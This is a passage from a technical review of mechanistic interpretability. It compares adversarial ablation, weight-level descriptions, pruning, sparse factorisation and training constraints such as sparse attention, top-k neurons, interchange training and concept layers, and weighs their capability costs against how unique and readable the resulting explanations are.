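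This test can distinguish between the two minimal circuits, the h circuit and the k circuit, in the four-unit XOR network, whose output is h₁ − 2h₂ + k₁ + k₂. The k circuit fails because an adversary can remove h₂ but leave h₁ in place. The output on the input (1, 1) is then 2, which counts as a 1, but the correct answer is 0. The k circuit worked under mean or zero ablation only because those methods removed h₁ and h₂ together. The h circuit passes because removing k₁, k₂ or both never changes an answer.

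Adversarial ablation rules out circuits that work only because of a chance cancellation, but it can still leave more than one circuit when units are duplicated. In the rectangle network, units a and b are duplicates and either is enough for a "yes", so the circuit with a alone works whether or not b is present, and the same holds for b alone.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) turns this idea into a method for analysing dense models. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple components and learns which components matter on each input. The paper calls a decomposition mechanistically faithful only if every set of components that includes the important ones reproduces the model's output. Training enforces this with adversarial ablations, which remove unimportant components fully or partly. The researchers applied the method to a four-layer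 language model with 67 million weights and used the result to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting small random effects on a particular input. One way to prevent this is to make the adversary choose one pattern of ablations for a whole batch of inputs.

It is still unclear how much the adversary helps in practice. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), removing the ablation losses and another loss from this method made its components easier to interpret on two larger models, though slightly less diverse and less useful for editing weights. This doesn't refute the approach, because components can be easier to interpret without being more faithful. Neither work tests whether adversarial ablation would have prevented the faults that Drori found in sparse models.

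### Explaining single weights

Another way to avoid the faults of pruning is to skip the search for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs to identify those places, such as one that checks whether the current token is *import* or *from*.

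Their score measures how well a description covers the places where the weight matters and leaves out those where it doesn't. Suppose the model's loss is 3.000 with the weight and 3.010 without it. Restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 3.001, so the description recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only where the description doesn't apply lowers the loss to 3.009, so those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 10%, which is 90% here. A description passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to at most half of the text.

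The strictest version requires a description to pass reliably across ten samples of new text. The rates below cover only nonzero weights.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from OpenAI) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (from Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (from Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

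Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report in the abstract that 12% to 31% of weights have such a description, which is higher than the strictest test supports. But the gap between sparse and dense models is clear, and it held when they changed the threshold or the language model that wrote the descriptions. The two story models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training data. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed reliably.

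One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers. Each of its nine incoming weights has its own description, and several of these descriptions distinguish between one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Describing the weights individually can therefore give detail that the label "number neuron" leaves out.

A description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes, because two mechanisms could use the same weight on the same tokens for different purposes. A description that passes may also not be the only one, since the method keeps the best of its candidates and others may score almost as well. Most of the descriptions depend on one token or its immediate neighbours, so they can't express a role such as "inside an open string".

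### Pruning a model after training

If zeros alone made a model easier to explain, a developer could train a dense model as usual and then delete most of its weights, which would take far less compute than sparse training. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this kind of pruning makes models easier to explain, removing 70% or 90% of the weights from vision transformers that classify images. Zhang then trained most of the pruned models further to recover accuracy.

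The weights became more modular as sparsity increased, dividing more cleanly into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. The gap in modularity between the model's weights and randomly shuffled weights rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. But the circuits for recognising particular classes did not shrink. They contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the models pruned with the main method.

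The pruned models' circuits looked three to nine times smaller when measured by number of weights. Zhang attributes this to the loss of weights everywhere in the network. Suppose a circuit has 20 nodes in one layer and 20 in the next, with all 400 possible connections between them. If pruning removes 90% of the connections at random, about 40 remain, but an analyst still has to interpret all 40 nodes. The original result for weight-sparse language models is based on edge counts, so this effect could account for part of it, though Drori's node counts suggest that it doesn't account for all of it.

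Zhang took several precautions against the faults of learned masks. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. Zhang also limited the normalization layers to keep them from amplifying the remaining nodes. Without this limit, the circuits of the dense model lost more accuracy than those of the most heavily pruned models, which could have made pruning look beneficial. Finally, Zhang compared only circuits that matched their models equally well, because a circuit can always be made smaller by making it less accurate.

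Even the order of the images in the search affected the results. When images of the target class came first instead of being shuffled with the rest, the difference between one pruned model and the dense model grew from 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points of all nodes.

The dense model's circuits did contain weights that were important for their classes. Zhang pruned the model without further training, then restored only the deleted weights inside one class's circuit. With the main pruning method, this undid 93% of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or random nodes undid at most 42%. For American alligators, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when the circuit's weights were restored.

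These results don't contradict the language-model experiments, because Zhang pruned after training. Sparse training can lead a model to organise its computation around the few connections it has, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that developed without that limit. Zhang suggests this explanation but didn't test it, and the studies also differ in model type, tasks and degree of sparsity. Training the same vision transformers with sparse weights from the start would be a more direct test.

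### Rewriting a dense model with sparse factors

A third option keeps the dense model's function but rewrites its weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices. This creates new units between the original input and output, each of which reads from a few input coordinates through A and writes to a few output coordinates through B. An analyst can then search for circuits among these units.

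The fit needs little data because it only has to reproduce the output of an existing matrix on typical activations. With one matrix replaced, the method used less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed for the same accuracy. Its circuits also needed fewer connections. The tests included models with up to 27 billion weights, although replacing a single matrix in a large model is much easier than replacing all of its matrices.

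Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2. Errors accumulated across the layers and gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44, slightly better than the 3.45 of a model trained with sparse weights from the start. This further training used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model, but that figure excludes the tokens used to train GPT-2 originally.

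On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar quality. On the other two, removing the supposed circuit from the model trained with sparse weights hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, while circuits in the rewritten model passed the test. However, about a third of the weights in both models were nonzero, so these results are weak evidence about models in which only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The gains in interpretability may be much larger in those models.

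Rewriting the weights also creates a new source of ambiguity. For any invertible matrix M, the factors AM and M⁻¹B have the same product as A and B. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives but not necessarily all. For example, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). If A is the identity matrix and B equals W, the factors have six nonzero entries in total, and the new units are copies of the inputs. If A equals W and B is the identity, the total is still six, but the new units are copies of the outputs, so limiting the number of nonzero entries doesn't determine which factors to use. The method also relies on an approximate search, so it may not find the sparsest factors even when they are unique.

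### Rival circuits in sparse models

None of these studies counted the rival explanations of a weight-sparse transformer. Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit for each task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim kept one description per weight. Zhang estimated uncertainty by resampling the image classes, not by repeating the search. Yan and colleagues compared the size and performance of circuits. Drori's repeated runs come closest to doing this. They show that at least one sparse model has circuits that pass the same criterion but give different outputs on new inputs. They don't show whether a dense model would have more such circuits.

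The collapse in performance after ablating a circuit does not rule out another circuit that can do the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found two circuits in GPT-2, a dense model, that each choose the right name in a sentence 100% of the time. They have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Deleting the first circuit from the full model leaves an accuracy of 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remain. The second circuit works when everything else is off, but not amid the other activity in the damaged model.

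Unlike the pruning of the sparse models, that search explicitly rewarded circuits whose removal damages the model. Even so, necessity and sufficiency together are weaker evidence of uniqueness than they appear.

Agreement between repeated runs is also weak evidence that a circuit is unique. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports highly consistent circuits across five seeds on a similar task in Llama-3.2-1B, a dense model. This is encouraging, because Barez and colleagues warn that learned masks are sensitive to randomness and training settings. But several runs can agree because one circuit is much easier to find than the others. The two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 appeared only when the search penalized overlap.

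The same kind of search could compare a sparse and a dense model with equal loss. OpenAI has released the weights of its sparse models, so other researchers can run this comparison. If sparse training removes rival explanations, the search should find fewer distinct circuits in the sparse model. Adversarial ablation could help exclude circuits that work only because the deleted parts cancel each other out.

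## Other training constraints and their cost in capability

Weight-sparse language models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense ones of similar capability. Other constraints leave the weights dense and restrict something else, such as the slope of the model's function, the number of active neurons or the tokens that attention can read. Some of them barely reduce capability. But the researchers who proposed them mostly measured how readable the resulting models are, not whether those models have unique explanations.

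### When a constraint costs something

The two-weight network computes y = w₂w₁x, and its training data lie on a line with slope 6. Requiring w₁ = w₂ doesn't raise the lowest achievable loss, because the pair (√6, √6) meets the requirement and fits the data perfectly. Requiring both weights to stay between −2 and 2 limits their product to at most 4, so the lowest achievable loss rises from zero to (6 − 4)² = 4 times the average of x². If the slope of the data had been 3, the same limit would not have raised the loss. A constraint raises the lowest achievable loss only if it excludes every solution that reaches the minimum without the constraint, and whether it does depends on the data.

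Adding a direct connection from input to output gives y = w₂w₁x + cx, where c is unconstrained. The loss returns to zero with w₁ = w₂ = 2 and c = 2. But the hidden unit now accounts for only 4 of the slope of 6, so an analyst who explains the network by its hidden unit misses a third of the computation. The split isn't unique either, since w₁ = w₂ = 1 with c = 5 fits equally well. This movement of computation into a part of the model that the constraint doesn't cover is called leakage. Because of it, a small measured drop in capability can mean either that the constraint suits the data or that the model is computing outside the constraint.

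Developers sometimes deliberately leave part of a model unconstrained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that Drori's sparse models have a dense output layer and lose less capability than fully sparse ones.

### Smoothness and input gradients

Many explanations of a prediction rely on input gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, points out that two models can agree on infinitely many predictions and still have very different gradients. For example, take

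f₁(x) = 2x

f₂(x) = 2x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01. But the slope of f₁ is always 2, while the slope of f₂ varies between −8 and 12. At some inputs, an analyst who looked at the gradient of f₂ would conclude that raising x lowers the output. The training loss hardly distinguishes the two functions, because it depends only on outputs.

Srinivas proposes training models to be robust, which makes them as smooth as possible. Suppose that two models' outputs differ by at most η everywhere, and that each model's slope changes by at most B per unit of input. If the slopes differ by s at some point, that difference shrinks by at most 2B per unit, so it stays above zero for a distance of at least s/(2B) on each side. Across both sides, the gap between the outputs changes by at least s²/(2B). The gap can't change by more than 2η, so s is at most 2√(ηB). With η =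 0.01 and B = 1, the slopes differ by at most 0.2. This limit doesn't apply to the function f₂, because its slope changes by up to 10,000 per unit.

Smoothness thus leaves much less room for gradients to differ between models with the same outputs. According to Srinivas, who studied the effect with Sebastian Bordt in 2023, it also makes gradients easier to read by lining them up better with what people perceive. Srinivas gives no figure for the loss of accuracy, which depends on the task. If the right answer jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle of an interval of length 1, a model whose slope can't exceed 10 has an average error of at least 0.025. The same limit doesn't reduce accuracy if the right answer changes gradually.

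Even a unique input gradient does not determine a model's internal mechanism. The three rectangle networks with outgoing weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) compute the same function, so they also have the same input gradients. Srinivas treats the arbitrariness of internal features as a separate problem and considers it an open question which regularizers would solve it.

### Disentanglement and reconstruction

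The trade-off between interpretability and performance appeared earlier in variational autoencoders. In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which uses a factor β to scale the penalty that pulls the latents towards their prior. They hoped that a larger penalty would give each latent a separate meaning, but it also makes each latent noisier, so the latents carry less information about the input.

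A linear example shows how raising β increases reconstruction error. Suppose the data have two independent Gaussian coordinates with variances 1 and 0.3, and the decoder assumes a noise variance of 0.1. At the optimum, each coordinate that the code represents has an expected squared error of 0.1β. The code drops a coordinate when 0.1β exceeds its variance, and the error for that coordinate is then its full variance. With β = 1, the total error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. With β = 4, the first coordinate has an error of 0.4 and the second is dropped, which adds 0.3, for a total of 0.7.

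Accepting this loss of capability does not guarantee a unique answer. In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, which included β-VAEs, the random seed still had a large effect on disentanglement. A strong penalty of this kind may also be unnecessary. In Nelson and colleagues' tests, ordinary autoencoders followed by independent component analysis did slightly better on average than three methods designed for disentanglement.

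β is also hard to choose in advance, because the error it causes depends on the data. In 2018 Danilo Rezende and Fabio Viola proposed GECO, a method in which the developer sets an acceptable error and training adjusts the strength of the penalty to stay within it.

### Sparse attention after pretraining

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, use GECO to simplify the attention of finished language models. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a little weight, so a plain penalty would shrink connections between tokens without removing them. Draye and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by a random gate that is either 0 or 1. The gate between two tokens is more likely to open when the query of one matches the key of the other. Training minimizes

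(expected number of open gates) + λ(L − τ),

where L is the prediction loss and τ is the target set by the developer. The factor λ rises when the loss is above the target and falls when it is below, which shifts the pressure between accuracy and sparsity.

On two-digit addition, a small transformer trained without the penalty spread information about each digit over all positions. With the penalty, the first layer read the two digits to be added, and the next layer read the carry only when there was one.

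The method also worked on larger models. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 0.44%. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task took nine attention heads instead of 61. Across the tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

Draye and colleagues say that their sparse models retain the original loss, but the targets they set were slightly higher, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. The sparse models also received extra training that the original models did not, which took 7 and 14 days on one H100 chip. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.2 1B, the sparse and dense versions both received further training on 5 billion tokens. They then found a fact in a long text with almost the same accuracy, 91.9% for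 the sparse version and 91.8% for the dense one.

The loss in capability may be small because many attention connections contributed little. In the dense GPT-2, heads in later layers directed much of their attention to the first token of the text, regardless of what that token was. Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so a head must assign weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Gates allow a head to attend to nothing, and in the sparse model attention to the first token was approximately zero from the sixth layer onward.

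Some computation may also have moved into the MLP blocks, which the penalty does not apply to. The main circuit counts covered only attention heads and connections, so they would not show this. Only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2, so an explanation of the sparse model may not apply to the original. Draye and colleagues measured the size of circuits but did not test whether a second training run would produce the same ones.

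### Neurons that respond to one thing

Other designs restrict the activations of neurons. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced softmax linear units (SoLU), which multiply each neuron's input aᵢ by

exp(aᵢ)/Σ exp(aⱼ),

where the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. Inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05, so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others. This makes it harder to spread a feature over many neurons. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, a larger share of neurons responded to a single concept, and language modelling did not suffer.

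Part of that success came from superposition that SoLU failed to remove, because the normalization layer after it can undo its effect. Suppose 1,000 neurons have inputs of 0.1 or −0.1, in a pattern that encodes some feature. SoLU shrinks these to about 0.0001 and −0.0001, but normalization enlarges them to roughly 1 and −1, with the pattern intact. Barez and colleagues list this leakage of superposition through normalization as the design's main limitation.

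Codebook features, from 2023, instead replace a layer's activations with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that restricting representations to a discrete vocabulary encourages distinct, often interpretable features without any labelling. An analyst can then record which entries are active instead of searching for directions. But another training run may learn a list that groups inputs differently.

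A recent successor sets a hard limit on the number of active neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons and the limit. In their main model, each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active pass on their outputs.

The readability test had a language model describe a neuron and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. For the model trained with the limit, the predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 60.5% of the time for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons, so the improvement came mostly from the limit rather than the extra neurons.

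The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per block to reach the same loss, so the limit multiplied the required width by eight. If the hardware computes every neuron, each layer requires roughly five times as much arithmetic. Across the 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015), where M is the width and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width at equal loss. Korznikov and colleagues expect larger models to absorb much of this overhead, because mixture-of-experts designs already widen MLP blocks without a proportional increase in compute.

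When researchers tried to compress the wide, sparse computation into a narrower dense block, each dense neuron blended about 150 of the sparse ones. This suggests that the task has many more useful features than a narrow block has neurons. If so, limiting the number of active neurons suits the data only if the block is also wide enough.

All 35 models started from the same random seed, so the experiment can't show whether retraining with a different seed would produce the same neurons. It does provide some evidence about rival circuits within one model. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons kept at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to "eat". When Korznikov and colleagues disabled these neurons, about 20% of that probability remained, so other neurons could partly support the same prediction.

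The model's own neurons can also be used to test dictionary methods, because their output vectors are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, each with as many entries as the MLP block has neurons and the same number active. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and its closest match was 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. Analysing only a block's outputs may therefore recover its neurons poorly, even when they already form a sparse code.

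### Training a network to follow a stated algorithm

A developer who knows how a task should be solved can train the network to solve it that way. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which turns interchange accuracy into a training objective. The developer writes down the intended algorithm and assigns each of its intermediate variables to a group of units. Training repeatedly substitutes a group's activations and adjusts the weights to bring the resulting output closer to the algorithm's answer.

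Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes AND, with inputs of 0 or 1:

u₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

u₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" when u₁ + u₂ − 1 is positive, which is correct for all four inputs. The intended algorithm stores x₁ in u₁ and x₂ in u₂. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), where u₂ is 0.5, and the analyst replaces u₁ with 0.45, its value on the input (1, 0). The algorithm now has two true values and outputs "true", but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false". The network and the algorithm agree on only 26 of the 32 possible substitutions (81.25%). After a single training step that slightly raised the main weights, they agreed on all 32, and the network was still correct on every ordinary input.

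If the training loss reaches zero, the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every substitution of the chosen variable. Leakage is harder here than in the designs above because, if the network computed its answer through other units, copying the chosen group of units would not change the output as the algorithm requires, and the loss would rise.

The constraint can improve performance. In one test, each image contains four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the others is the right answer. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions in the training images, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. ResNet-18 got 0% of the test images right after ordinary training and 93.9% after interchange training. The improvement depended on substituting activations from one position into another, which exposed the later layers to a digit's activations in positions where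 that digit never appeared. Without these substitutions, test accuracy was 0.09%, while swapping parts of the training images gave 90.9%. The method therefore supplied extra information about the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. Each substitution requires running the network on two inputs.

A test with BERT shows more clearly that a network can answer correctly without following the intended algorithm. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Swapping phrases between training examples gave perfect accuracy, but the network seldom followed the algorithm under substitutions. Interchange training achieved nearly 100% on both measures only when Geiger and colleagues assigned the intermediate variable to the seventh layer or later. Accuracy was lower when they assigned it to one of the first few layers, probably because the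 network had not yet done enough processing to compute the variable's value. Training a network to follow a correct algorithm can therefore reduce accuracy if the developer assigns a variable to the wrong layer.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) also notes that different assignments of variables to units can give different results. Interchange training fixes one assignment, but another algorithm could still fit the network. Geiger and colleagues measured agreement with the intended algorithm and did not search for others that fit. The method requires someone to write the algorithm down, which nobody can do for most of what a language model does.

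### Language models with named concepts

Concept bottleneck models need less prior knowledge, because the developer names the concepts, such as "sports" or "formal tone", but not the algorithm that uses them. In the original 2020 design, a network predicts the concepts from the input and then computes its answer only from them. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains that this strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy, because the list of concepts may leave out information the task requires.

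The bottleneck can also leak other information through small differences in a concept's activation if that activation can take any value between 0 and 1. To prevent this, *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir et al., 2026) replaces the concept layer of an image classifier with written captions. The classifier receives only the captions, so no visual signal can bypass them. The model that writes the captions could still use words that hint at the answer.

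In February 2026 Guide Labs released a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept layer, which it describes in *Steerling-8B* (2026). The layer sits just before the output and splits the final representation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for about 101,000 concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

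The three parts add up to h exactly, whatever the concept vectors are, because ε is defined as h − k − u. If a token's score is 6, named concepts might contribute 3, unnamed ones 2 and the remainder 1, or the contributions might be 1, 2 and 3, and both splits would be exact. Only the additional training objectives make the split meaningful. One of them randomly removes ε during training so that the model relies on it less.

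Madsen and colleagues report that named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the contributions to the scores in the finished model. That figure doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute alone. The unnamed ones can be meaningful too. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs reports finding thousands of them, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters.

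Madsen and colleagues ran several experiments on models with about 1.5 billion parameters that show where computation goes when the concept layer can't hold it:

- **Removing ε.** All contributions then had to come from concepts, but the loss rose sharply. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.
- **Compressing the unnamed concepts.** Giving them fewer independent directions reduced the concepts' share of the scores from about 90% to 80%, with no loss in capability. The remainder took over the difference.
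- **Using only predicted concepts.** Training normally replaces some of the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels. Phasing this out early left capability unchanged, but a score for how well concepts matched their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching 3.7.

The last two experiments show that capability measures can miss a failure of interpretability, because a developer who looked only at the loss would have seen no difference.

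The evidence on how much the concept layer reduces capability is also weaker than Guide Labs' summary suggests. Madsen and colleagues report a small, constant penalty at equal compute, but this is a shift in the exponents of their scaling laws, not in the loss itself. For ordinary next-token models, the loss fell with compute to the power −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it. Taken literally, these exponents imply that the models with the layer would eventually be better. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to the smallest models, where the layer, whose size is fixed, makes up as much as 89% of all parameters, compared with about 4% at eight billion parameters.

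The training budgets of the two kinds of model overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, and at that size the comparison is with other developers' models. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more compute averaged 57.8%. The smaller budget could explain some of the gap. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to label the training text with concepts. Labelling 1.24 trillion tokens with a 0.6-billion-parameter annotator adds about 2% to the training compute, not counting the work of creating the concept list.

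Madsen and colleagues argue that their recipe reduces the number of possible explanations, because every training run uses the same named concepts and the same additive split. But two runs could still assign different weights to the same concepts on the same text. The recipe also leaves the layers below the concept layer unconstrained, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to make those layers understandable.

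### The costs side by side

| Constraint and model | Measured cost | Equal compute? | What the researchers measured about explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly zero weights, small language models | 100 to 1,000 times more compute at equal loss | No, equal loss | Circuit size |
| Smoothness | No figure in Srinivas's post | – | Whether gradients match human perception |
| VAE penalty raised from β = 1 to 4, two-coordinate example | Squared error rises from 0.2 to 0.7 | Yes, but calculated and not measured | Disentanglement, in experiments by Locatello and colleagues |
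| Sparse attention, GPT-2 | Loss of 3.50 instead of 3.48 | No, sparse model trained longer | Circuit size |
| Sparse attention, OLMo-7B | Loss of 2.29 instead of 2.25 | No, sparse model trained longer | Circuit size |
| Sparse attention, Llama 3.2 1B | Almost no change on two retrieval tests | Roughly, equal further training | Share of active connections |
| Eight active neurons per block, five-layer models | Eight times as many neurons at equal loss | No, equal loss and training data | Accuracy of neuron descriptions, circuit size |
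| Interchange training, ResNet-18 | None: test accuracy rose from 0% to 93.9% | No, extra runs and information | Agreement with the intended algorithm |
| Concept layer, small models | Small shifts in scaling exponents | Yes | Match between concepts and names |
| Concept layer, Steerling-8B | 51.6% on benchmarks, compared with 57.8% | No, the other models used 2 to 16 times more | Match between concepts and names |
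| Concept layer without a remainder, 1.5 billion parameters | HellaSwag accuracy of 31% instead of 36% | Roughly, equal training data | Concepts' share of the scores |

Small differences in loss for sparse attention correspond to larger differences in compute. If loss scales as compute to the power −0.060, as in Madsen and colleagues' ordinary models, a dense model could match the sparse OLMo's higher loss with about 75% of the original training compute, and the sparse GPT-2's with about 91%. These conversions are rough, because the exponent comes from other models and data, and they leave out the compute spent on making attention sparse. Even so, sparse attention reduces capability far less than training with mostly zero weights, probably because the penalty leaves most of the network unconstrained.
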